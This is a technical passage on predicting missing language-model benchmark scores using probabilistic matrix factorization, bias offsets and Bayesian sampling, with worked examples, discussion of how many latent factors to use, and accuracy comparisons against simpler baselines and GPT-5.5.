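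u = (1.0 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1.0² + 0.8² + 0.25) = 1.76 / 1.89 = 0.93

The predicted score on the third benchmark is 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.84. If that benchmark has a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 15, the prediction is 50 + 15 × 0.84 = 62.6 points.

PMF also gives the uncertainty of this prediction. Salakhutdinov and Mnih (2008), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization using Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, give the general formula for a vector of any length. With one factor, the precision of u (one divided by its variance) is the precision of the prior plus a contribution from each known score:

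1/1 + (1.0² + 0.8²)/0.25 = 7.56

The variance of u is therefore 1/7.56 = 0.132. The new score also has noise, so the variance of the prediction is 0.9² × 0.132 + 0.25 = 0.357. The standard deviation is 0.60, or 9.0 points.

If the assumptions hold, the true score has about a two-thirds chance of being within 9.0 points of 62.6 and a 90% chance of being between about 48 and 77. This range is wide for a model with two known scores on strongly related benchmarks. Most of the width comes from the noise variance, which is an invented figure here.

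The calculation treats the percentages themselves as Gaussian. If the predictor works with logits instead, the range becomes lopsided when it is converted back to percentages. In the small example, the Maths column's logits have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so a standardized prediction of 0.84 ± 0.60 becomes 82%, with a range from 69% to 90%.

### Shrinkage and the noise floor

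Repeating the calculation with fewer known scores shows how the prediction depends on their number. Scores are in points, and the last row gives the limit as the number of known scores grows.

| Known scores | Factor | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 | 15.4 |
| First benchmark only | 0.96 | 63.0 | 9.6 |
| First and second | 0.93 | 62.6 | 9.0 |
| Unlimited | exact | 50 + 13.5 × factor | 7.5 |

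When a model has no scores, its factor stays at the prior mean of zero and the prediction is the benchmark's average. The prediction's standard deviation is 15.4, slightly more than the column's 15, because a loading of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.25 imply a total variance of 0.9² + 0.25 = 1.06 instead of 1.

With one score, the penalty pulls the prediction part of the way back to the average. Without the penalty, the factor would be 1.2 and the prediction 66.2. The penalty multiplies the factor by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which removes a fifth of the prediction's distance from the average. With two scores, it removes only 13% of the distance, lowering the prediction from 64.5 to 62.6. The prediction is still slightly lower in the third row of the table than in the second because the second score was less impressive than the first.

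Mnih and Salakhutdinov saw this shrinkage in the Netflix data. For customers with fewer than five ratings, PMF was virtually no more accurate than predicting each film's average rating.

Shrinkage affects benchmarks in the same way. Suppose that only two models had scores on the third benchmark, with factors of 0.5 and −0.3, and that the prior variance for loadings is also 1. The penalty would multiply the estimated loading by 0.34/(0.34 + 0.25) = 0.58, so a loading that should be 0.9 would be estimated at about 0.52. The prediction for the new model would drop from 62.6 to 57.2, even though its own two scores hadn't changed. A very strong and a very weak model would give a much better estimate of the loading than these two, which are both close to average.

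The first known score cuts the standard deviation by nearly 6 points, and the second by less than 1. Twenty known scores on benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 would bring the standard deviation to 7.7 points. It cannot fall below 7.5, because knowing the factor exactly would still leave the noise on the third benchmark, which has a standard deviation of √0.25 × 15 = 7.5 points.

The floor can be lower for a different benchmark or a different set of factors. Part of the residual may follow a pattern that several benchmarks share, which an additional factor could capture. Another part may be random variation between runs, which shrinks if testers average repeated runs. The part specific to the benchmark will remain.

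### Offsets for models and benchmarks

Some models score higher than others on almost every benchmark, and some benchmarks are harder than others for almost every model. Plain PMF has to represent these differences through products of factors, but separate offsets can represent them more directly. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above the average film, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than the average customer. A first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The factors then only have to account for how Joe's taste in this kind of film differs from what these averages suggest.

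BenchPress uses this bias-decomposed form:

x̂ᵢⱼ = x̄ + (x̄ᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ⱼ − x̄) + uᵢ·vⱼ

Here x̄ is the average of all observed scores, x̄ᵢ is the average observed score for model i, and x̄ⱼ is the average observed score for benchmark j. BenchPress subtracts these offsets from the observed scores and fits two latent factors to the residuals, using alternating ridge regression with a penalty weight of 0.1. This amounts to PMF on the residuals with a noise variance one tenth of the prior variance.

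Standardizing gives every column an average of zero, so the offsets x̄ⱼ and x̄ are both zero. The formula reduces to x̂ᵢⱼ = x̄ᵢ + uᵢ·vⱼ, which differs from plain PMF only by adding the model's own average, x̄ᵢ.

This changes the predictions for a model with few scores. For the new model with a single score of 1.2, the offset is 1.2 and accounts for the whole score, so the factors add nothing. The prediction for the third benchmark is 50 + 15 × 1.2 = 68.0 points, compared with 63.0 from plain PMF. With both scores, the offset is 0.95 and the prediction is 64.3 before any correction from the factors, compared with 62.6 from plain PMF.

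BenchPress shrinks the correction but not the offset. When a model has few known scores, BenchPress therefore predicts scores close to that model's own average, while plain PMF predicts scores close to each benchmark's average. The model's average is the better guide if the few known scores are typical of the model. But if a developer has published only its best results, the offset is too high and raises every prediction for that model by the full amount of the error. Koren and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating the offsets together with the factors and applying the penalty to both.

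Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured a median error of 4.6 points for the bias-decomposed form on their matrix, compared with about 8.2 for plain PMF. The offsets may not account for the whole difference.

### Sampling many possible fits

The standard deviation of 9.0 points was calculated as if the loadings 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 were exact. In a real matrix, a loading may be estimated from eight scores, and its uncertainty should widen the range for every prediction that uses it. The most probable fit leaves out this uncertainty because it consists of a single set of factors. A fully Bayesian version uses all plausible sets, each weighted by its probability given the scores.

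No formula gives this weighted average exactly, so Salakhutdinov and Mnih approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution. Each sample is a complete set of factors, made by randomly changing the previous one. The changes follow rules that make each set appear, in the long run, in proportion to its probability.

They use a simple form of MCMC called Gibbs sampling. Each round replaces each model vector with a random draw from its distribution given the current benchmark vectors. For the new model in the worked example, that distribution is a Gaussian with a mean of 0.93 and a variance of 0.132. The sampler then does the same for the benchmark vectors. This resembles alternating ridge regression, except that each step draws a random value around the ridge solution instead of taking the solution itself.

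Each sample gives a prediction for every missing cell. If three samples put the new model's factor at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and the third benchmark's loading stayed at 0.9, the predictions would be 58.1, 63.5 and 68.9 points. In a full run, the loading would also vary between samples. The final prediction is the average of the samples' predictions, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

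That standard deviation leaves out the noise in the new score unless the sampler adds noise to each prediction. In the worked example, it is 4.9 points counting only uncertainty about the factor and 9.0 points with the noise included. An error estimate should include the noise, but the standard deviation without it is enough to find the most uncertain missing cell, because PMF assumes the same noise variance for every cell in standardized units.

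Zhao and colleagues applied this approach to their own score matrix. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler, which changes all the factors together and uses the slope of the probability to find promising directions. They discarded the first 500 samples, which tune the sampler and move it away from its starting point, and kept the next 100. With ten factors for each of the 108 models and 176 data sets, each sample contains 2,840 numbers. Together, the samples give a prediction and a spread for every missing cell. How well the spreads match the actual errors needs to be tested on held-out scores.

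Their basic version fixes the prior variances at 1. This is convenient, but with ten factors it gives the dot product of two such vectors a prior variance of 10, whereas a standardized column has a variance of 1. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization for Making Personalized Recommendations* (Salakhutdinov, Mnih and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for the statistics software PyMC, suggests that choosing the variances in advance may have caused the overfitting in its film example.

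Salakhutdinov and Mnih's remedy is to treat the mean and variances of the model vectors, and the correlations between factors, as unknowns with broad priors of their own, instead of assuming a mean of zero and a fixed variance. Each round of sampling first draws these quantities from their distribution given the current vectors, then draws new vectors.

The data then determines how strong the shrinkage is. If the existing models' factors had a variance of only 0.5, the penalty weight in the worked example would double to 0.5, and the prediction from one known score would fall from 63.0 to 60.8. A model with few known scores also moves towards the typical model in the matrix instead of towards zero. And if two factors tend to rise together, evidence about one shifts the estimate of the other.

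On Netflix's ratings with 30 factors, this version had an RMSE of 0.8994, compared with 0.9154 for the most probable fit of plain PMF. Zhao and colleagues used the same idea with different priors, one for the factors' correlations and another for their standard deviations. The approach helped when the matrix was very sparse and made almost no difference when scores were plentiful.

The standard test of whether a sampler has run for long enough compares several independent chains of samples. Because rotated factors give the same predictions, two chains may settle on different rotations and appear inconsistent. Salakhutdinov and colleagues therefore run a single chain and track quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the overall size of the vectors and the prediction error. Comparing the predictions of several chains would also work.

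### Several metrics for one benchmark

Some benchmarks report more than one metric. For yes-or-no questions, Zhao and colleagues recorded accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds) and F1, which combines precision and recall. For open questions, they used BARTScore and BERTScore, two automatic measures of how well an answer matches a reference text. Including several metrics turns the score matrix into a three-dimensional table of models, data sets and metrics.

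One option is to fit a separate PMF for each metric, but a sparse table may not have enough scores for that. Their extension, probabilistic tensor factorization, keeps one vector per model and one per data set and converts their product into each metric with a straight line:

xᵢⱼₛ ~ N((uᵢ·vⱼ)wₛ + bₛ, σ²)

Each metric s has a slope wₛ and an intercept bₛ, both with Gaussian priors of variance 1. For example, if accuracy has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and F1 has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 0.1, then a product of 0.8 predicts an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.82. If a paper reports only the F1 of 0.82, fitting can recover a product of about 0.8, which helps estimate the model's factors and predicts the missing accuracy.

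The extension assumes that a single number per model and data set determines all the metrics. This assumption can be badly wrong for precision and recall. For example, a test might ask whether an object appears in a picture, where the right answer is "yes" half of the time. A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% and a recall of 100%, while a model that guesses at random has 50% for both. If accuracy has a nonzero slope, both models need the same product to get the right accuracy, so the extension predicts the same recall for both.

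Sharing information between metrics improved predictions only when scores were scarce. With 90% of the scores hidden, it reduced the overall RMSE from 0.327 to 0.290 compared with fitting each metric separately. With 20% hidden, it raised the RMSE from 0.175 to 0.205, and predictions of BARTScore worsened most. Zhao and colleagues suspect that BARTScore's relation to the other metrics isn't linear.

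## Choosing the number of factors

Fitting PMF requires first choosing its rank, the number of latent factors. With too few factors, the predictions miss real differences, such as Model C's lead over Model A on Search in the small example. With too many, the extra factors fit the noise in the known scores, and the predictions for the missing scores get worse.

### Two ways to choose

One way to choose the number of factors is to hide some of the known scores, predict them with one factor, then two, then three, and keep the number with the lowest error. The other is to run SVD on a block of the matrix with no missing scores and count how many components are needed to explain most of the variance.

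If the scores on two benchmarks are standardized and have a positive correlation r, the leading component explains (1 + r)/2 of their total variance. Maths and Science have a correlation of 0.95, so one number per model explains 97.5% of the variance and nearly reproduces both scores. For Maths and Search, which have a correlation of 0.05, one number per model explains only 52.5%.

Explained variance and held-out error can lead to different numbers of factors. Adding a component never lowers the explained variance, so the analyst has to pick a cut-off, such as 90%, and the count depends on that choice. Held-out error has a minimum, but the number of factors at which it occurs depends on how many scores there are to learn from. A real but weak factor can explain some variance in a complete block and still make predictions worse in a sparse matrix, because its values are too hard to estimate.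 The complete blocks also consist of popular models and popular benchmarks, while the hidden scores can come from anywhere in the observed part of the matrix.

### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried both approaches on the BenchPress matrix. For the held-out test, they ran Soft-Impute at different ranks and measured the median percentage error, with each error taken as a percentage of the true score. The median was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, whether the scores were raw percentages or logits.

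To stop the predictor from copying a close relative of the target model, they also removed the 17 newest models from the matrix and predicted each one separately from the older models' scores and two thirds of its own. Rank 2 was still the best with logits. With raw percentages, ranks 1, 2 and 3 had about the same error and their 95% intervals overlapped, so the raw-percentage results don't show which of these ranks is best.

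They also ran SVD on four complete blocks, after subtracting each benchmark's average. The last two columns show the share of the variance explained by one component and by two.

| Benchmarks | Models | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Subtracting the averages leaves a block of six models with at most five components, so the top two would explain at least 40% of the variance even in random data. The block with 42 models is the best supported, but it covers only four benchmarks, and one component explains 90% of their variance. A 90% cut-off would give one factor for that block and two for each of the others.

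The best rank also varies with the method. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos tuned plain PMF, it did best with three or five factors, depending on how they transformed the scores. Non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative factors, did best with one. They set the rank of BenchPress's own bias-decomposed form to 2 because of the Soft-Impute result, without tuning it. That form also adds each model's average score, so it effectively describes a model with three numbers.

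### What the two factors represent

To interpret the factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole matrix at rank 2 and ran SVD on the result. The first component looks like general capability. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the highest values on it, and Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B have the lowest. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and no single subject dominates. The models' values on this component have a rank correlation of 0.89 with their average standardized scores.

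More than three quarters of the filled-in matrix is the predictor's own output, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore repeated the comparison using only observed scores, and found that 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first component. But at least four of the benchmarks (OmniDocBench and three hallucination rates) measure errors, so stronger models should score lower on them. Only two benchmarks did not correlate positively, so unless someone reversed the error columns first, at least two of them correlate with general capability in the wrong direction.

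The second component separates coding and long-document benchmarks, such as BigCodeBench and RepoQA, from web search and competition maths benchmarks, such as BrowseComp-ZH and AIME 2026. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score higher on it than the much newer GPT-5.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that it could reflect how much a model was trained on each kind of task. The benchmarks' age may also matter, because the maths contests date from 2026, while BigCodeBench dates from 2024.

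Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a similar pair of components in a different collection of scores. The first, general capability, accounted for about half of the variance. Models with high values on the second did relatively well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly on vision and advanced maths. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the title.

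Four of the five highest models on BenchPress's second component are also versions of Claude, and advanced maths is again at the opposite end. But the match is loose, because BenchPress also has web-search agents at that end, and Epoch AI's second component was barely larger than random data would produce.

### Counts from one to eight

Other analyses have found anywhere from one factor to eight. Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. To explain 90% of the variance, Smola needed two components for the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for 56 tests of text-embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison), and eight for 114 benchmarks merged from nine leaderboards. MMLU's subjects share a multiple-choice format and differ only in topic, so it makes sense that they need the fewest. The merged benchmarks are more varied, but their score matrix is only 31%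 full, and errors in the estimated correlations can look like extra components.

The number of factors also depends on the rule used to choose it. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. They used factor analysis, which separates variance shared across tasks from variance specific to one task. They chose the number by combining an 85% cut-off with Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component that explains more variance than one standardized benchmark has. Kaiser's rule is lenient when there are few models. It would keep more than a dozen components from a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns.

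The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found were fairly stable. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared with little change. Some merged or disappeared when they fitted only six or seven. They named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings, including "general NLU" (natural language understanding), "long-document comprehension" and "grad-level reasoning". Some factors are weak. For example, the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor explains only 14% (0.38²) of the variance in that task. The researchers describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and interpretability, and don't claim it is the only correct number.

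A stricter rule is parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component of random tables of the same size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this rule to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five factors among 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. One of them accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared.

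The first studies disagreed about the number of factors. By Kearns's account, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but these fit the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac (2024) could not fit categories from a theory of human intelligence to 591 models, and ended up with one general factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Kearns reports that the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos report 85%. Kearns also reports an average loading of 0.81, which supports the lower figure because 0.81² is about 0.66.

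### Whole benchmarks and single questions

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, used a formula that needs no cut-off. If the components explain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the variance, then

effective dimensions = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The result is 1 if one component explains everything, and 5 if five components explain equal shares. In the small example, it is 1.05 for Maths and Science and 2.0 for Maths and Search.

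The right number of factors depends on whether each column is a whole score or a single question. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, has 1.1 effective dimensions if each column is the score on one of its 14 subjects, but 6.8 if each column is one of its 12,257 questions. Averaging over many questions cancels out luck and narrow gaps in knowledge, so the subject scores mostly reflect overall strength. Single answers still contain all that variation, and much of it is noise. According to Sha and Zhao, marking answers only as right or wrong roughly doubles the number of effective dimensions by itself. BigCodeBench, with 1,140 programming tasks, has 29 effective dimensions by the formula, but only eight or nine of its components can be distinguished from chance.

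Category scores can also suggest more factors than single questions do. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software functions correctly, the second component explains 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% of the variance in single questions. This may be because each category is a single column, so a small, unusual category counts as much as a large one. Sha and Zhao warn that category scores can inflate the count by up to five times, but their MMLU-Pro figures show the opposite effect.

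PMF predicts whole-benchmark scores, so the relevant number of factors is the one for whole benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to question-by-question results because a three-factor model was stable and interpretable. That is a good reason when the aim is to describe models, but a different number might predict missing scores better.

### Few factors do not mean few abilities

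A sparse matrix supports only a few factors, however many abilities language models have, so the BenchPress result does not show that they have only two. Some benchmarks in BenchPress have only eight scores, so with eight factors, each of those benchmarks would have as many loadings to estimate as it has scores. Smola calls the BenchPress data "estimation-limited", because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

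A rough calculation shows how a real ability can go undetected when there are few scores. Suppose a third factor accounts for 3% of the variance in standardized scores, and the noise variance is 0.25. Without shrinkage, estimating one more number from n scores adds about 0.25/n to the expected squared error of a prediction. For a benchmark with 8 scores and a model with 15, the minimums in BenchPress, the added error is 0.031 + 0.017 = 0.048. The third factor could remove only 0.03, so including it makes the prediction worse. If the benchmark and the model had 80 scores each, the added error would be 0.006, and the third factor would help. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that a third factor may emerge as their matrix grows.

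The use of the median error could also hide a useful factor. If a third factor corrected large prediction errors on a tenth of the benchmarks and had no other effect, the median error would barely change.

A wide range of model strengths also makes one factor dominate. Suppose overall strength has a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and a separate coding ability has a standard deviation of 5. Strength then accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variance on a coding test. Among leading models whose strength has a standard deviation of only 5 points, it accounts for half. The BenchPress matrix covers such a wide range, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5.

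*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect with the same formula as Sha and Zhao. Keeping only the better half of the models raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.9 to 2.9 on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and from 2.1 to 4.8 on a set of twelve benchmarks. On LiveBench, which has seven benchmarks, the number rose from 2.6 to 4.7, but only 19 models were left, and random scores in a table of that size would give about 5.

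In a set of 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI, the number fell from 7.1 to 5.7. Those 49 models were already all leading ones, and using half as many models lowers this number even when the scores are random. A team that compares only leading models may therefore need more factors than BenchPress uses, but it will have fewer models to estimate them from.

Model size can also be mistaken for an ability. In Kearns's analysis, the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns included size as a separate variable and put the scores on a scale similar to the logit, two factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

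Epoch AI offers two explanations for a dominant factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once, so the scores rise together. Existing scores look much the same in both cases, but future ones may not. If the abilities are separate, a developer could train a model heavily on coding and neglect everything else. Factors learned from earlier models would then overestimate its scores on other benchmarks because its coding scores are high.

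## Accuracy on hidden scores, compared with simpler methods

To test a score predictor, researchers hide some of the known scores, fit the predictor to the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden scores. They need a second batch of hidden scores to choose settings such as the rank and the penalty. If they tried 300 combinations and reported the one with the lowest error on the test scores, that low error would be partly luck. The test can't check predictions of results that developers withheld.

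A prediction error is hard to interpret without a simpler method's error for comparison. BenchPress was about equally accurate on the HELM and Every Eval Ever matrices, but guessing each benchmark's median score was off by 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever. BenchPress's error was therefore 30% lower than that of guessing the median on HELM and 59% lower on Every Eval Ever.

### What a prediction has to beat

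In the small example, Model D's Science score is missing, and matrix factorization with one latent factor predicted 27. Suppose the true score is 25.

| Method | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Science average | 63 | 38 |
| Science average, adjusted for D's other scores | 41 | 16 |
| Regression on Maths | 26 | 1 |
| One latent factor | 27 | 2 |

The Science average, 63, is the mean of the other three models' scores. The adjusted version subtracts D's average shortfall on the other benchmarks. D scored 30, 27 and 8 points below average on Maths, Coding and Search, a mean of about 22, so the prediction is 63 − 22 = 41. The regression fits a straight line to the three models with both Maths and Science scores. The line rises 0.925 Science points for each Maths point, and D's Maths score is 40 points below those models' average, so the prediction is 63 − 0.925 × 40 = 26.

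The latent factor predicts hidden scores much more accurately than either average, but no more accurately than a straight line fitted to one other benchmark's scores. A paper that compares matrix factorization only with averages leaves out the strongest of the simpler methods. In principle, factorization improves on the regression by using all of a model's scores, and it still works when a model has no score on the nearest benchmark.

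### Random hiding in a complete matrix

Zhao and colleagues ran all 108 vision-language models on all 176 data sets themselves, so they could hide any share of the 19,008 scores at random and check every prediction against the true score. The table shows the RMSE, in percentage points, on the 149 data sets that use accuracy.

| Scores hidden | "Global mean" | "Mean of means" | PMF |
|---|---|---|---|
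| 20% | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.8 |
| 60% | 19.0 | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 17.4 | 15.3 |
| 95% | 22.7 | 19.1 | 22.8 |

These figures come from fitting PMF to accuracy and BARTScore together. When Zhao and colleagues fitted it to accuracy alone, the RMSE was again 7.3 points with 20% of the scores hidden, and it was 15.9 points with 90% hidden.

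PMF loses little accuracy until most of the matrix is hidden, then gets worse quickly. With 95% hidden, PMF has to estimate 2,840 factors from about 950 scores, or roughly nine per model and five per data set, and the mean of means is more accurate. An extended version with Bayesian priors and extra information about each model, such as its size and type of image encoder, did better. In a separate test that covered all six metrics, it had an RMSE of 18.6 points on accuracy with 95% hidden, compared with 20.2 for the mean of means.

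Both baselines are weaker than they could be. The "global mean" explains 47.5% of the variance in accuracy, which a single fixed number couldn't do. It is probably each data set's own average, because Zhao and colleagues normalize the scores first. The "mean of means" averages the model's mean, the data set's mean and the global mean. If the last two are zero after normalization, it adjusts the prediction only a third as much as the model's mean alone would. In the small example, it would predict about 56 for D on Science, while the full adjustment gives 41. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the full adjustment or a regression on the nearest data set, so their results don't show how much PMF improves on the best simple method.

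The matrix also has many near-duplicates. Of the 108 models, 63 come from one research project, Prismatic VLMs, which trained many variants of the same design. Four of them differ mainly in the number of passes through the training data (1.25, 1.5, 2 or 3). Among the data sets, 20 are topics from the English version of MMBench and 20 are topics from the Chinese version. When the tester hides scores at random, a score from a similar model or data set is usually still visible. The 7.3-point error is therefore a fair estimate for a team comparing variants of its own model, but probably too low for a model with a new design.

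A method with a lower RMSE isn't always better at finding the best model. Zhao and colleagues also ranked the models on each data set, apparently using known scores where they had them and predictions elsewhere. In what seems to be the test with 20% of scores hidden, PMF ranked the best model first on 69% of the data sets, compared with 75% for the mean of means. The mean of means predicts scores close to the average, so it rarely ranks a model with a hidden score first. It usually picks the model with the highest known score, which is correct whenever the best model's score wasn't hidden. PMF ranked the full list of models more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.90 for the mean of means.

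Neural networks did worse than PMF on this matrix. With 20% of the scores hidden, the RMSE on accuracy was 7.4 points for PMF, 8.6 for deep matrix factorization, which finds the factors with a neural network, and 18.7 for a graph neural network. The graph network was hardly better than always predicting the data set's average. It treats each whole percentage from 0 to 100 as a separate category, so its design doesn't encode that 67 is close to 68. In a test that Zhao and colleagues describe as hiding 80% of the scores, the RMSE was 15.6 points for PMF and 28.9 for deep matrix factorization, though PMF's error matches their other results for 90%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that neural networks need more data than the 19,000 scores in their matrix. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless chose a neural factorization for a much smaller matrix.

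### Twelve methods on public scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos included the regressions that Zhao and colleagues left out. They combined 12 prediction methods with 7 transforms of the scores and tested all 84 combinations on the BenchPress matrix. For each of 30 splits, they hid a random half of every model's known scores. The table gives each method's result with the logit transform. Errors are percentages of the true score.

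| Method | Median error | Hidden scores predicted | Place among the 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on similar models | 7.75% | 72% | 1 |
| Factorization with offsets (BenchPress) | 7.77% | 100% | 2 |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 7.95% | 79% | 7 |
| Soft-Impute | 8.49% | 100% | 19 |
| Average of similar models | 9.40% | 100% | 27 |
| Small neural network | 9.65% | 100% | 34 |
| Non-negative factorization | 10.12% | 100% | 39 |
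| Nuclear norm minimization | 10.97% | 100% | 47 |
| Average of similar benchmarks | 11.15% | 100% | 49 |
| Model's average | 11.83% | 100% | 56 |
| Plain PMF | 13.07% | 100% | 68 |
| Benchmark's average | 15.56% | 100% | 78 |

The regression on similar benchmarks extends the straight-line fit from the small example. It picks up to seven benchmarks that predict the target well, fits a separate line for each, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the lines that fit better. The regression on similar models does the same with rows instead of columns. Both need at least five scores in common to fit a line, and they leave a cell blank if no line qualifies.

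In score points, the median error was 4.63 for factorization with offsets and 4.69 for each of the regressions. This comparison probably favours the regressions, because they skip the cells with the least support, which are likely to be the hardest, while factorization has to predict every cell. Comparing the methods only on cells that all of them filled would be fairer, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report that. Still, for a cell with good neighbours, a few linear regressions seem to be about as accurate as matrix factorization. The main advantage of factorization is that it also predicts the 20% to 30% of cells that the regressions skip.

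The choice of transform mattered less than the choice of method. Factorization with offsets had an error of 7.8% with either the logit or the similar probit, 8.3% with untransformed percentages, and 9.7% with a logarithm, which squeezes high scores together.

The ranking also held on the larger matrix from August 2026. Factorization with offsets had the lowest median error, 4.43 points. The best regression had a median error of 4.49 points and left 21% of the cells blank.

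Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried observational scaling laws, a 2024 method by Ruan and colleagues that summarizes each model using a fixed set of standard benchmarks. The median error was 5.94 points when they used the eight best-covered benchmarks. The method doesn't suit this matrix because it was designed for nearly complete tables and for predicting strong models from weaker ones.

### What the offsets contribute

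BenchPress's offsets reduce to the model's average in standardized units, so the "model's average" row gives the error of the offsets alone, 11.8%. Soft-Impute uses two factors without offsets and has an error of 8.5%, or 5.10 points. BenchPress uses both and has an error of 7.8%, or 4.63 points. Adding offsets to a good two-factor fit therefore lowers the error by at most about half a point, because part of that gain may come from BenchPress averaging ten fits.

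Plain PMF came 68th, with a median error of 8.16 points. Its lack of offsets can't explain this, because Soft-Impute has none either and did better. Poor tuning is a more likely reason. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried several ranks for PMF but apparently only one penalty, compared with three for the version with offsets. With two factors and a penalty close to zero, PMF minimizes the same error as this version of Soft-Impute, so it should be able to get close to Soft-Impute's 5.1 points. Nuclear norm minimization, another low-rank method, may also have been poorly tuned. Its best penalty was always the largest one tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

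PMF's poor result on the BenchPress matrix roughly matches what Zhao and colleagues found when scores were similarly scarce. With half of the BenchPress scores hidden, about 15 remain per model and 10 per benchmark. In Zhao and colleagues' test with 90% hidden, about 18 remain per model and 11 per data set. PMF's RMSE in that test was 23% lower than the global mean's. On the BenchPress matrix, its median error was 19% lower than that of the benchmark's average. The two studies use different measures and different versions of PMF, so this is only a rough comparison, but plain PMF has little advantage in both.

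### GPT-5.5 as the predictor

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores directly, one per prompt. Each prompt listed the target model's known scores and the scores of five similar models, including their scores on the target benchmark. The researchers asked for a quick numerical estimate with no explanation. They tested the prompt both with the real names of the models and benchmarks and with labels such as "Benchmark A" in their place.

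| Predictor | Names visible | Median error (points) | Median error (% of true score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 3.50 | 5.86% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 4.70 | 7.89% |
| BenchPress | no | 4.63 | 7.77% |

With names visible, GPT-5.5 was clearly more accurate than BenchPress. Without them, it was slightly less accurate.

The 1.2 points gained from the names could come from memorized scores or from useful background knowledge. The hidden scores are public, so GPT-5.5 may have seen some of them in training and reproduced them instead of predicting them. But the names may also have let it use information about what a benchmark tests and which models are good at that kind of task. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but a test using only models released after GPT-5.5's training data ends would, because their scores couldn't have been in that data.

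The 3.50-point error is therefore too optimistic for a team with an unreleased model. Background knowledge would still help predict the new model's scores, but nobody has published them. Even the anonymous version may not rule out memory completely, since a list of exact scores could identify a well-known model.

The anonymous result also suggests that a good prediction needs only a small part of the matrix. Using scores from five similar models and the target's own scores was almost as accurate as fitting factors to the whole table. But BenchPress is much cheaper to use because it fills every cell at once, while a language model has to generate a paid answer for each one.

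### Agentic benchmarks

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 8 models on 54 agent benchmarks. They ran each model with two scaffolds, which gave a matrix with 16 rows. With three attempts at each of 6,627 tasks, the experiment cost more than $300,000, or about $350 per cell.

They analysed the complete matrix in the same way as Zeng and Papailiopoulos and found that one component explained most of the variation, with the scaffolds adding one more component. They then chose benchmarks one at a time to best represent the others. After 12 choices, each of the other 42 benchmarks had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12.

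This is evidence that agentic scores overlap, but a correlation of 0.7 is a weak basis for skipping a run. A linear regression with that correlation explains 49% of the variance, so its RMSE is still 71% of the RMSE from always guessing the average. The 16 rows also cover only 8 models, each appearing twice, and the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold, so the correlations rest on little more than eight independent cases.

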